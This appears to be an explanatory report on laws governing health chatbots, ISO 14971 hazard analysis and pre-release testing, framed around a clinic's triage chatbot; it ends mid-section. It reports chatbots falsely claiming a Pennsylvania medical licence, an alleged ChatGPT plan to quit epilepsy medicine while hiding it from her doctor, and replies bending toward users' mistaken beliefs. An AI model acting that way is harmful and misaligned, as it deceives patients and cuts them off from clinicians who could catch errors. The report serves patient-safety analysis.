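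AB 3030, passed in 2024, requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to disclose when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health. It does not apply to OpenAI when a consumer asks ChatGPT a question. In an online chat, the clinic must prominently display a notice throughout the conversation that AI is generating the messages, and must explain how to reach a human. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the law exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, and does not cover administrative matters such as scheduling and billing. The state enforces the law against facilities and clinics through its licensing powers, and the medical boards enforce it against physicians.

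The newest law, AB 1979, could matter most to the clinic. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026). Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a clinic may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. Physicians who break the rule answer to the medical boards, and a licensing board can seek an injunction when the violation amounts to unlicensed practice.

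AB 1979 doesn't list the functions that need a licence, so the clinic can't tell from the text whether its chatbot's triage advice needs one. The law exempts communication that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders. A nurse who triages patients by phone exercises professional judgement, and a board could well argue that software doing the same job needs a licensed person to oversee it. The clinic could reply that a leaflet can tell people with chest pain to go to hospital without such oversight. Its safest course is to have a nurse approve routine and urgent recommendations before patients see them, while the chatbot shows a fixed emergency message immediately. The nurse's review would also bring the approved recommendations within AB 3030's exemption.

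The bill faced heavy opposition. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists Epic as an opponent and Kaiser Permanente as opposed unless amended. Opponents said the bill did not distinguish AI that informs a clinical decision from AI that replaces one. Lawmakers dropped a requirement that no clinical decision rest solely on a system's output but kept the ban on independent performance, the part that affects a chatbot with no clinician in the conversation.

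### State laws on therapy and companion chatbots

States have gone further in regulating chatbots for mental health than for any other area of care. The table shows four of these laws. Its summaries come from *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), written on 25 October for an app maker's website.

| State and start date | Whom it binds | Main prohibition | Enforcement |
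|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 7 May 2025 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Selling or sharing what users type, or using it to target advertisements | Up to $2,500 per violation, Division of Consumer Protection |
| Nevada, 1 July 2025 | AI providers, schools and clinicians | Presenting an AI as a therapist or doctor, or programming it specifically to provide mental health care | Up to $15,000 per violation, Division of Public and Behavioral Health |
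| Illinois, 1 August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy, and licensed clinicians | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 per violation, Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
| Tennessee, 1 July 2026 | Anyone advertising an AI system | Claiming that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation, and individuals can sue |

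Utah's law permits mental health chatbots but requires them to tell users that they are AI before the user can start, when the user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. Illinois also bars clinicians from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with their clients.

Four more states followed in 2026. Rhode Island copied the Illinois structure almost word for word. Vermont bars companies from offering mental health services to the public unless a professional provides them or they form part of an approved study. According to Manatt Health, the Colorado and Maine laws restrict how licensed professionals use AI in therapy. In California, both houses of the legislature passed SB 903 with a single vote against. Senator Steve Padilla's office said the bill would prohibit AI from providing or advertising therapy, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026)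 records that the governor vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists all of these states except Utah and California as having a ban. "Ban" is too strong a word for Tennessee's law, which restricts only what people claim about an AI system. Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" also seems to allow a general-purpose chatbot to answer a question about anxiety. The clinic's chatbot could give triage advice to a patient with panic attacks at little legal risk under these laws, but a series of coping exercises would look much more like therapy.

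A larger group of laws covers "companion" chatbots, which hold continuing, human-like conversations with users. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists such laws in force in New York, California and Hawaii, with nine more states due to follow in 2027. Most of the 2026 laws require the operator to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services, and six forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health care providers. Whether a symptom chatbot counts as a companion depends on each state's definition. The crisis referral is worth building in either way, because some people who report poor sleep or exhaustion to a symptom chatbot are suicidal.

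### Practising medicine without a licence

State licensing laws generally reserve diagnosing, treating and prescribing for licensed professionals, and also forbid anyone else to claim a licence. Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, only a medical doctor may practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth" as authorised to do so, for instance by using the title of physician. Software can't hold a licence or be sued, so a state that objects to a chatbot has to argue that the company is practising medicine through it.

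Pennsylvania made that argument on 1 May 2026, when it sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create and talk to invented characters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as a "Doctor of psychiatry". He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then said it held a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

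The state wants an injunction, and under the Act it doesn't have to show that the chatbot injured anyone. No court had ruled on the claim by late July, according to Manatt Health. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that chatbots on five other sites, including Replika and Talkie, also supplied false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a journalist tested them. In some of those tests the journalist had written the doctor character's description, so the results show that the sites don't block such claims but reveal little about how often an ordinary user would meet one.

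Pennsylvania's case rests on a false title and a false licence, so a win would leave open the harder question of whether a state could stop the clinic's chatbot, which claims neither. The state would have to show that asking about one patient's symptoms and recommending a level of care is itself the practice of medicine. That argument is plausible when a chatbot names a likely diagnosis and a treatment for a particular person, and weaker when it only says how soon to seek care. Companies already design products to stay outside the practice of medicine. The California State Assembly's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) describes voice agents from Hippocratic AI that prepare patients for appointments and follow up after procedures, tasks which the company says don't require a licence. Lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa instead proposed licensing AI providers through a separate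 medical board, but neither bill passed.

### Utah's exemption for prescription renewals

Utah grants temporary exemptions. Its AI policy office can sign a "regulatory mitigation" agreement, which relieves a company of selected state rules for a limited time while it tests a service on real patients under agreed conditions. In January 2026 the office signed one with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, a decision that normally belongs to a licensed prescriber. The agreement reduces human review in phases, which Manatt Health sets out:

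1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, physicians review the renewals afterwards.
3. After that, reviewers check 5–10% of renewals each month, with quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI escalated and a yearly review of performance and outcomes.

If physicians found no wrong renewals among the first 250, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/250)). If they found none among all 1,250 renewals in the first two phases, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or 24 wrong renewals in every 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the drug, since a needless renewal of a skin cream matters far less than one of a blood thinner. These limits assume that the reviewers catch every error and that later patients resemble the early ones.

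On 20 April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. It objected that nobody had consulted it before the launch and that licensed practitioners should oversee refills. State officials refused the next day, noting that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in advance, but they promised to consult the board about future health care agreements. Their answer was reasonable for the first phase, but it doesn't address the second, in which a patient can receive a wrong renewal before any physician sees it.

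A Utah agreement can't waive federal law, and it has no effect in other states. Another company, UpDoc, took the federal route and announced in late June that the FDA had cleared a product in which a patient-facing language model adjusts medication doses within limits that the patient's clinician sets. The health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device, which is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's announcement, so a buyer should check the clearance and its exact wording in the FDA's database.

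### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not a product is a medical device. If the clinic's software company advertised without evidence that its chatbot "spots emergencies as reliably as a nurse", the claim would be deceptive even if it later proved true for most patients. The FTC can order a company to stop, and can seek civil penalties if a company breaks such an order or one of the agency's specific rules. It doesn't approve chatbots in advance and acts mostly after they are on sale.

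In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, paying particular attention to children and teenagers. Such an inquiry gathers information and doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. Manatt Health found no new FTC activity on health AI between its first-quarter review and late July 2026. States also enforce their own consumer laws, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) notes that Kentucky has separately accused Character Technologies of exposing minors to harm. Patients who want compensation need a different kind of claim, which a later section covers.

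### Health privacy in the United States and Europe

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health plans, most health care providers and the "business associates" that handle identifiable patient information for them. It therefore applies to the clinic's chatbot. The clinic needs a contract that binds the software company to protect the data, and the software company needs a similar one with the foundation model's developer if conversations pass through that developer's servers.

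The same patient typing the same symptoms into a consumer chatbot usually has no HIPAA protection, because the company isn't acting for a provider or a health plan. If the patient downloads a record from the clinic and uploads it to such a chatbot, HIPAA doesn't cover that copy either. The patient has to rely instead on the FTC, the company's own privacy policy and state laws that vary. Liu and Liu warn that users may mistake a chatbot's sympathetic tone for a promise of legal confidentiality.

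California is closing part of this gap. From January, AB 1979 will treat a business that offers consumers a "health care chatbot" as a health care provider under the state's medical confidentiality law, though for no other purpose. That restricts how the business can share, sell or use medical information for marketing, and a violation that causes economic loss or personal injury is a crime. The definition covers only chatbots that their makers market as facilitating or supporting health services, so it excludes a general-purpose chatbot whose maker never mentions health, even if people often ask it health questions. ChatGPT's feature for connecting medical records is more likely to be covered. The bill's author, Assembly Member Mia Bonta, cited such features in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot as a reason for the law.

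The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as when the person gives explicit consent or a professional bound by secrecy uses the data to provide care. The rule covers consumer chatbots as well as hospitals, and it extends to conclusions about a person's health that the software infers from the conversation. A company that plans to use personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people must assess that risk before it starts. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Britain has kept very similar rules.

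### The EU AI Act's transparency duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU has been revising the timetable for a separate duty to mark AI-generated text in machine-readable form, so providers need to check the date for their own products.

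The identity duty covers a health chatbot whether or not it is a medical device. A provider can satisfy it with one clear sentence at the start of the conversation, and it sets no standard for the chatbot's medical ability. Britain has no equivalent statute, although pretending to be a registered doctor is an offence there.

### Federal efforts to override state law

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge those it considered too burdensome and the Commerce Department to list them by 11 March 2026. The Commerce Department hadn't published the list by late July. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override these laws.

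Its only court action by then concerned Colorado's broad law on AI discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April, the Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court halted enforcement. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that largely exempts providers covered by HIPAA and medical devices that the FDA regulates.

A bipartisan draft in Congress from June would block state laws on AI model development for three years. It expressly exempts state laws on the use of AI and laws that apply to everyone. Most of the rules in this section concern use or professional titles, so they would probably survive. The draft had not become a formal bill by late July, and Moen found no federal statute on AI therapy in late October. Delaying compliance in the hope of federal relief is therefore risky.

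### Whether disclosure protects patients

Many of these laws rely on disclosures, which can tell users that they are talking to AI, that the answer isn't medical advice, or how to reach a human. The first two are cheap, and companies have little reason to resist them, but they probably don't prevent much harm.

Language models have largely stopped including disclaimers in their answers to medical questions. In a 2025 analysis of medical safety messages, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put the same medical questions to successive generations of models. About 26% of answers from 2022 models included a disclaimer, compared with under 1% from 2025 models. The analysis counted only disclaimers in the answers, not permanent notices that an app displays beneath the chat. Those notices may meet legal requirements, but people soon stop reading them because they never change.

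Labels can influence people who do notice them. In 2024, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people medical answers that differed only in their stated source. Participants rated the advice as less reliable, and were less willing to follow it, when the label said AI had helped to write it. However, they were judging written scenarios, and someone in pain may behave differently.

A notice that people heed lowers their trust in good advice as well as bad. Suppose the clinic's chatbot correctly sends 16 of the month's 20 emergencies to the emergency department and misses the other four. If the notice leads a quarter of patients to do the opposite of what the chatbot advises, one of the four missed patients goes to hospital but four of the 16 stay at home, so fewer emergency patients reach hospital than without the notice. The result changes if doubtful patients phone the clinic instead, so AB 3030's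 requirement to explain how to reach a human is probably more useful than its AI label, provided that someone answers.

Liu and Liu argue for safeguards as well as disclaimers, such as detecting a crisis and checking for dangerous drug combinations. A warning tied to the patient's own symptoms is more useful than a general one. "Call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm or you become short of breath" gives a patient something to act on if the chatbot's first judgement was wrong. The clinic has to display the AI notice in any case, but it shouldn't count the notice as protection against a missed emergency unless tests with patients show that it changes what they do.

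## Listing the ways a chatbot can harm a patient and rating the risks

A company can follow every rule on licences, notices and privacy and still sell a chatbot that sends a patient with a heart attack to a routine appointment. Device makers look for such dangers with a hazard analysis, in which they list what could go wrong, trace how it would happen, and estimate how often it would hurt patients and how badly. Most follow ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices. Makers can also use it for products that some countries don't class as devices, so falling outside device law is no reason to skip the analysis.

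### The ISO 14971 process

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the current edition of the standard, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For the clinic's chatbot, advice that understates urgency is a hazard. A patient who reads that advice at home during a heart attack is in a hazardous situation, and the harm is the heart damage or death caused by the delay.

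Jos van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, explains the process as the convener of the working group behind the standard. It has six steps:

1. Plan the work and set the criteria for acceptable risk.
2. Assess the risks, starting from the intended use and foreseeable misuse.
3. Control the risks that fail the criteria, check that the controls work, and look for new risks that they create.
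4. Weigh all the remaining risks together against the benefits.
5. Confirm before release that the team carried out the plan.
6. Collect information after release and reopen the analysis when it changes the picture.

The standard doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. The company has to set one in its plan, before it has any results, because a team that already knows its chatbot misses 5% of emergencies will be tempted to accept 5%.

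Little official guidance covers adapting the process to language models. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), guidance published in June on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI. The clinic's software company therefore has to work from the general standard.

The company must first write down who will use the chatbot and for what. Suppose it is for adults describing their own symptoms in English, at home, to learn which of four levels of care they need. The company must then list reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the standard defines as unintended use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. Here, that includes a parent asking about a feverish child, someone asking how to stop taking an antidepressant, and someone writing in Spanish.

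### Hazards specific to language models

A missed emergency is usually the most serious entry on the list. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), the Mount Sinai evaluation, included a written case of a man with asthma who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health mentioned an early sign of failing ventilation but discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences", and most replies advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the same evaluation, it never under-triaged textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. The danger seems to lie in conditions that are urgent because of how they are likely to progress. *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (CBS News, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging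 a similar failure with a real patient, who says ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in the lung.

Needless alarm does less damage per patient but affects more patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 24-year-old with a three-day sore throat who could eat and drink normally and should have stayed at home. When the description included only his symptoms, 13 of 16 replies advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

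A chatbot can harm a patient by giving the wrong dose, missing a drug interaction or suggesting a bad plan for stopping a medicine. *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor") (Guetta, 2026) reports a lawsuit by the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle who had epilepsy. They allege that she died after following a ChatGPT plan to come off her medicine, and that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. If the parents' account is right, the secrecy was a separate hazard, because her doctor was the person most likely to catch the error.

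An answer can also be accurate but omit something the patient needs to know. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) measured how often three models recognised all the warning signs in high-risk respiratory cases. ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 44 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 39 and Grok 4.1 in 34. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that high average accuracy can coexist with clinically important omissions and missed referrals.

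Confabulated facts are easier to spot, at least for an expert. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, from the US patient safety nonprofit ECRI, reports that chatbots have invented body parts in reply to medical questions. ECRI also asked a chatbot whether a surgical team could place an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, and it wrongly said yes, although that placement risks burns.

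Agreement with a user's mistaken belief is harder to measure. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's triage advice shifted 13% of the time when a relative or friend had played the symptoms down, against 3% without that detail. The odds ratio was 11.7, but the shift was less serious than that suggests, because 30 of the 32 shifted replies were still within the range that physicians considered acceptable. Agreement may be more dangerous when the belief is a delusion. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. They cautioned that it remains unclear how far such reports reflect new illness or existing illness getting worse.

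In a mental health crisis, the hazard is often that a safeguard fails to appear. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies, but in none after they added normal blood results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. The banner appeared for only four of 14 versions of suicidal cases, and more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one. Another lawsuit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, alleges that ChatGPT's treatment advice contributed to a crisis.

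Some groups may get worse answers than others. Earlier research cited by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that general-purpose models changed their recommendations when told a patient's race or sex. Their own test found no significant effect, but its results are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews four studies of triage tools used by real patients. None of the studies compared accuracy between demographic groups or recorded patients' language. A clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients should still log worse answers in Spanish as a hazard and mark the likelihood as unknown. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), the general companion guidance to the standard, has a section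 on risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Until the clinic has tested the chatbot in Spanish, it can rate this hazard by severity alone.

### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the patient's clinicians, describes the best-known published case of physical harm after chatbot advice. For three months, a 60-year-old man replaced his table salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. He then came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Doctors once used bromide as a sedative, but too much of it causes psychiatric and neurological symptoms. His blood bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He became paranoid, hallucinated and tried to escape. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

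The clinicians are certain about the poisoning but much less certain about ChatGPT's part in it, because they never saw the conversation. The man told them he had read about the harms of salt, decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment, and read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. They infer from the dates that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and suspect that the answer was about some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. ChatGPT said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know.

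Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticised headlines that made the case sound more dramatic than the medical report did.

If the man got an answer like the one the clinicians got, it may have contained no false statements, since bromide does replace chloride in some chemical uses. The hazard would then have been a missing warning, which a fact-checker comparing the answer with a chemistry textbook would not have caught. The chatbot might have prevented the harm by asking what the substitute was for. The case shows that this sequence of events can happen, but it doesn't provide a rate for the likelihood column, and the two models he may have used are now several generations old.

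### What the ECRI ranking measures

ECRI put the misuse of AI chatbots first in its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards* for 2026, ahead of a sudden loss of access to electronic systems. The organisation draws on member surveys, literature reviews, its own device testing and incident investigations, according to Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard*.

ECRI ranks hazards by how urgent it judges them, which need not match how often or how severely they cause harm, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. Chatbots' first place therefore doesn't mean that they injure the most patients. ECRI also tested only common general-purpose chatbots and deliberately left out health products such as ChatGPT Health. The clinic's software company can use the ranking as a reason to do a hazard analysis and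 ECRI's examples as prompts for its own list of hazards, but it can't take a probability from either.

### A hazard log entry for missed emergencies

The company records its analysis in a hazard log, which the NHS clinical safety standards in England also require. Suppose it now sells the chatbot to 100 practices like the original clinic, each with 1,000 symptom conversations a month. That makes 100,000 conversations. Assume that 2% are true emergencies and that the chatbot under-triages 5% of those:

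100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 100 missed emergencies a month

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Advice less urgent than an emergency needs |
| Hazardous situation | The patient reads the advice and delays going to hospital |
| Worst harm | Death or permanent injury |
| Causes | The patient leaves out a key symptom; the model discounts a warning sign; a relative's reassurance sways the reply; the supplier changes the model |
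| Likelihood now | 100 missed emergencies a month |
| New control | Fixed red-flag rules, assumed to catch half |
| Likelihood afterwards | 50 a month |
| Reopen the entry | After any model change or reported missed emergency |

Each practice would have about one missed emergency a month and might put it down to bad luck. Only the company, or someone else who pools the reports, could see the pattern.

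The three inputs multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the result.

| Assumptions | Missed emergencies a month |
|---|---|
| As above | 100 |
| 50,000 conversations | 50 |
| 1% emergencies | 50 |
| 2% of emergencies under-triaged | 40 |
| 10% of emergencies under-triaged | 200 |
| 4% emergencies, 10% of them under-triaged | 400 |
| The same, with a control that catches half | 200 |

The under-triage rate is the least certain input. Alamoudi and colleagues' pooled estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 92%. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured 52%, which would mean over 1,000 missed emergencies a month, but that figure rests on only two medical scenarios. As the table's last row shows, if both true rates are twice what the company guessed, a control that works exactly as hoped still leaves twice as many missed emergencies as the original estimate.

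A missed emergency does not always harm the patient. Van Vroonhoven splits the probability of harm into the chance that the hazardous situation occurs (P1) and the chance that it then leads to harm (P2). Here P1 is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Some patients will ignore the advice, or get worse and call an ambulance in time. If one in ten missed emergencies leads to serious harm, P2 is 10%, and ten patients a month are seriously harmed, or one for every 10,000 conversations.

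Companies often place such results on a chart with severity along one side and probability, from "improbable" to "frequent", along the other. Van Vroonhoven allows probabilities per use or across a population, and the choice can move an entry several squares. One in 10,000 conversations sounds remote, while ten patients a month sounds frequent. The monthly count is less misleading for a product used this much.

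### Comparing the controls

Van Vroonhoven says that makers choosing controls should first remove the hazard through the design, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and instructions, such as disclaimers.

Fixed red-flag rules are ordinary code that checks for answers such as chest pain with breathlessness and shows an emergency message whatever the model writes. They have the best evidence of the five controls compared here, though it isn't strong. All four real-world studies in Alamoudi and colleagues' review tested tools built on rules or decision trees. None reported a serious adverse event, but none had systematically looked for one. The studies also tested rules as complete products, not as a safety net around a language model. Rules cost little to run, and most of the expense is clinicians' time to write and update them.

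The main new hazard of these rules is over-triage. If they caught 50 of the 100 missed emergencies but also fired in 2% of the 98,000 other conversations, they would needlessly tell 1,960 people to go to the emergency department, or about 39 for every emergency caught. In a Dutch study in the review, 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the advice. If the same share went, nearly 1,200 people would turn up needlessly. Correct warnings don't always work either. In a US study of a COVID-19 tool, 53% of the patients it had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, though some may not have needed to.

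Retrieval makes the model answer from approved documents. It should help most with facts such as doses and interactions, and less with judgement. In the asthma case, the model already had the relevant facts but weighed them badly. The main continuing drawback of retrieval is that the chatbot depends on whoever approves the documents and keeps them current. In September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering only from official government sources. Gounder put 37 health questions to it for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* and found errors as well as correct answers. A wrong answer may be more persuasive when it cites an official source.

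Follow-up questions are easy to add and would have suited the bromide case. The closest evidence on whether they help comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who tested each scenario with and without findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The extra information raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, and the chatbot no longer sent the patient with the sore throat to a doctor once it had his negative strep test. It didn't help in emergencies, where under-triage was slightly higher with the findings, though that difference could be due to chance. Better questions may therefore reduce needless alarm more than missed emergencies. Most patients can't supply laboratory results anyway. A long list of questions also delays someone who should already be on the way to hospital, so the chatbot should ask about red flags first.

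Refusing to answer is an easy way to keep the chatbot from giving wrong advice, but the patient still has the problem. Someone who gets "I can't help with that" at five in the morning may ask a general-purpose chatbot instead, or give up. Refusal works best when the request is narrow and dangerous and the chatbot tells the patient where else to get help. The clinic's chatbot could decline to write a plan for stopping epilepsy medicine, explain that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and give the number of a pharmacist or doctor who can help that day.

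ISO's final draft of its machine-learning guidance called human oversight critical for devices that act with little user involvement, but human review is the most expensive control. Reviewing 100,000 conversations a month at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, the work of about 33 full-time nurses, or a third of a nurse for each practice. Reviewing only the 10% with the most worrying symptoms would take three or four nurses, but they would miss patients whose worrying symptoms the software had overlooked. Review before the patient sees the advice adds delay, and a nurse who has approved hundreds of sound recommendations may stop reading closely. Checking a small sample afterwards is no substitute, because it would find few missed emergencies. At this volume, the 20 conversations a day that Hartford HealthCare planned to check would turn up about one every seven weeks.

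Combining controls helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a chatbot misses 100 emergencies a month, two controls that each catch half of them would leave 25 only if the controls failed independently. Red-flag rules and a nurse reading the transcript both depend on what the patient typed, so both will miss a patient who doesn't mention his arm pain.

### Judging the risk that remains

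The chatbot might still miss 50 emergencies a month after the company adopts the red-flag rules. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the chatbot replaced. If patients deciding alone would fail to seek care in 8% of emergencies, or 160 a month, the chatbot would be an improvement. If it replaced a nurse phone line that misses 1%, or 20 a month, it would add 30 missed emergencies a month. The company needs local data to know which comparison applies, and the answer may differ between its 100 practices.

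It also has to consider the remaining risks together, because several small ones can add up to an unacceptable total. That total includes the 50 missed emergencies, the needless hospital visits, the medicine errors and the hazards whose likelihood nobody has measured. If the benefits don't outweigh the total risk, van Vroonhoven's options are to add controls, change the product, restrict its use or abandon it. For the clinic's chatbot, restricting its use could mean excluding pregnant patients, or withdrawing the self-care recommendation for anyone who reports chest pain or trouble breathing.

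## Testing the chatbot's answers before release

The 5% under-triage rate for emergencies in the hazard log for the clinic's chatbot is a guess. Before release, the software company can replace it with a measurement by giving the chatbot cases with agreed answers and counting its mistakes. This test is cheap enough to repeat after every model update, but it covers only what the chatbot writes. Finding out whether patients understand and follow the advice requires a trial with real people. The results also depend heavily on how the testers set up the test. In 2026, two research teams tried chatbots on the same four emergency cases and reported under-triage rates ranging from 17% to 52%.

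### Choices that affect the result

Most tests use vignettes, which are short written patient cases with an agreed correct answer. Doctors who write them tend to include what a doctor would want to know, such as exactly when the pain began. Real conversations show what patients actually say, but the company needs patients' permission to use them, and few contain emergencies. At the clinic's rate of 2%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 emergencies. Test designers therefore add more. The overall score then no longer reflects the clinic's mix of patients, so they have to report results separately for each level of urgency.

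To set the correct answers, several doctors usually classify each vignette independently and then settle their differences. Researchers report the doctors' agreement as kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Even when three colleagues have a high kappa, a doctor elsewhere might disagree with all of them. For borderline cases, designers can accept two adjacent levels of urgency as correct. This avoids marking the chatbot wrong where either level is reasonable, but it also counts as correct some advice that a stricter doctor would call a mistake.

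Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but patients usually get prose. Someone then has to judge whether "get seen today, and go to hospital if it gets worse" means an urgent appointment or the emergency department. The clinic's chatbot always ends with one of four levels of care, so its testers don't have to interpret the recommendation. They should still read the rest of the reply, because a paragraph of reassurance can lead a patient to ignore a correct recommendation.

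Doctors are the most trusted graders, but they are slow. If the company runs 500 vignettes ten times each and a doctor spends three minutes on each reply, grading takes 250 hours, and the company would have to pay for it again after each model update. A language model can grade the same replies in a few hours at low cost. But it may miss the kinds of errors that the chatbot makes, or give higher grades to replies written in its own style, so testers need to compare its grades with doctors' grades on a sample of replies.

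The definition of failure should reflect how much an answer could harm the patient. Telling a heart attack patient to see a doctor tomorrow or to rest at home is under-triage in both cases, but the advice to rest is more dangerous. The company should write down its definition and its pass mark before it sees any results, for the same reason it sets its limit on acceptable risk in advance.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

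Many health questions have no single right answer. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which grades replies against rubrics, or lists of what a good reply should and shouldn't contain. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, covering themes such as emergencies and handling uncertainty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful content, and a reply's score is the points it earns as a share of the maximum.

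A rubric for a message about chest pressure might give 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about breathlessness, 5 for explaining possible causes and 4 for plain language. A reply that meets every criterion except the ambulance one earns 15 points out of 25, or 60%. A company that uses rubrics for safety testing should therefore report the emergency criteria separately, and could fail any reply that misses one of them.

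A language model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers in HealthBench. Its verdicts matched doctors' verdicts about as well as different doctors' verdicts matched each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Outside testers can check the grader themselves using the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, an open-source version that includes a separate set for this purpose and a set of harder conversations.

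HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026 and covers clinicians' consultations, documentation and medical research. In about a third of its examples, doctors had tried to expose weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports.

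The conversations are harder than usual and a reply can lose points for minor gaps, so a score of 59.0 does not mean that 41% of the replies were unsafe. Length also affects the score, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, and doctors may write less than a chatbot even without time pressure. LLM Reference, a site that tracks model scores, treats the length-adjusted score as the one to compare.

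### Counting harmful errors and omissions

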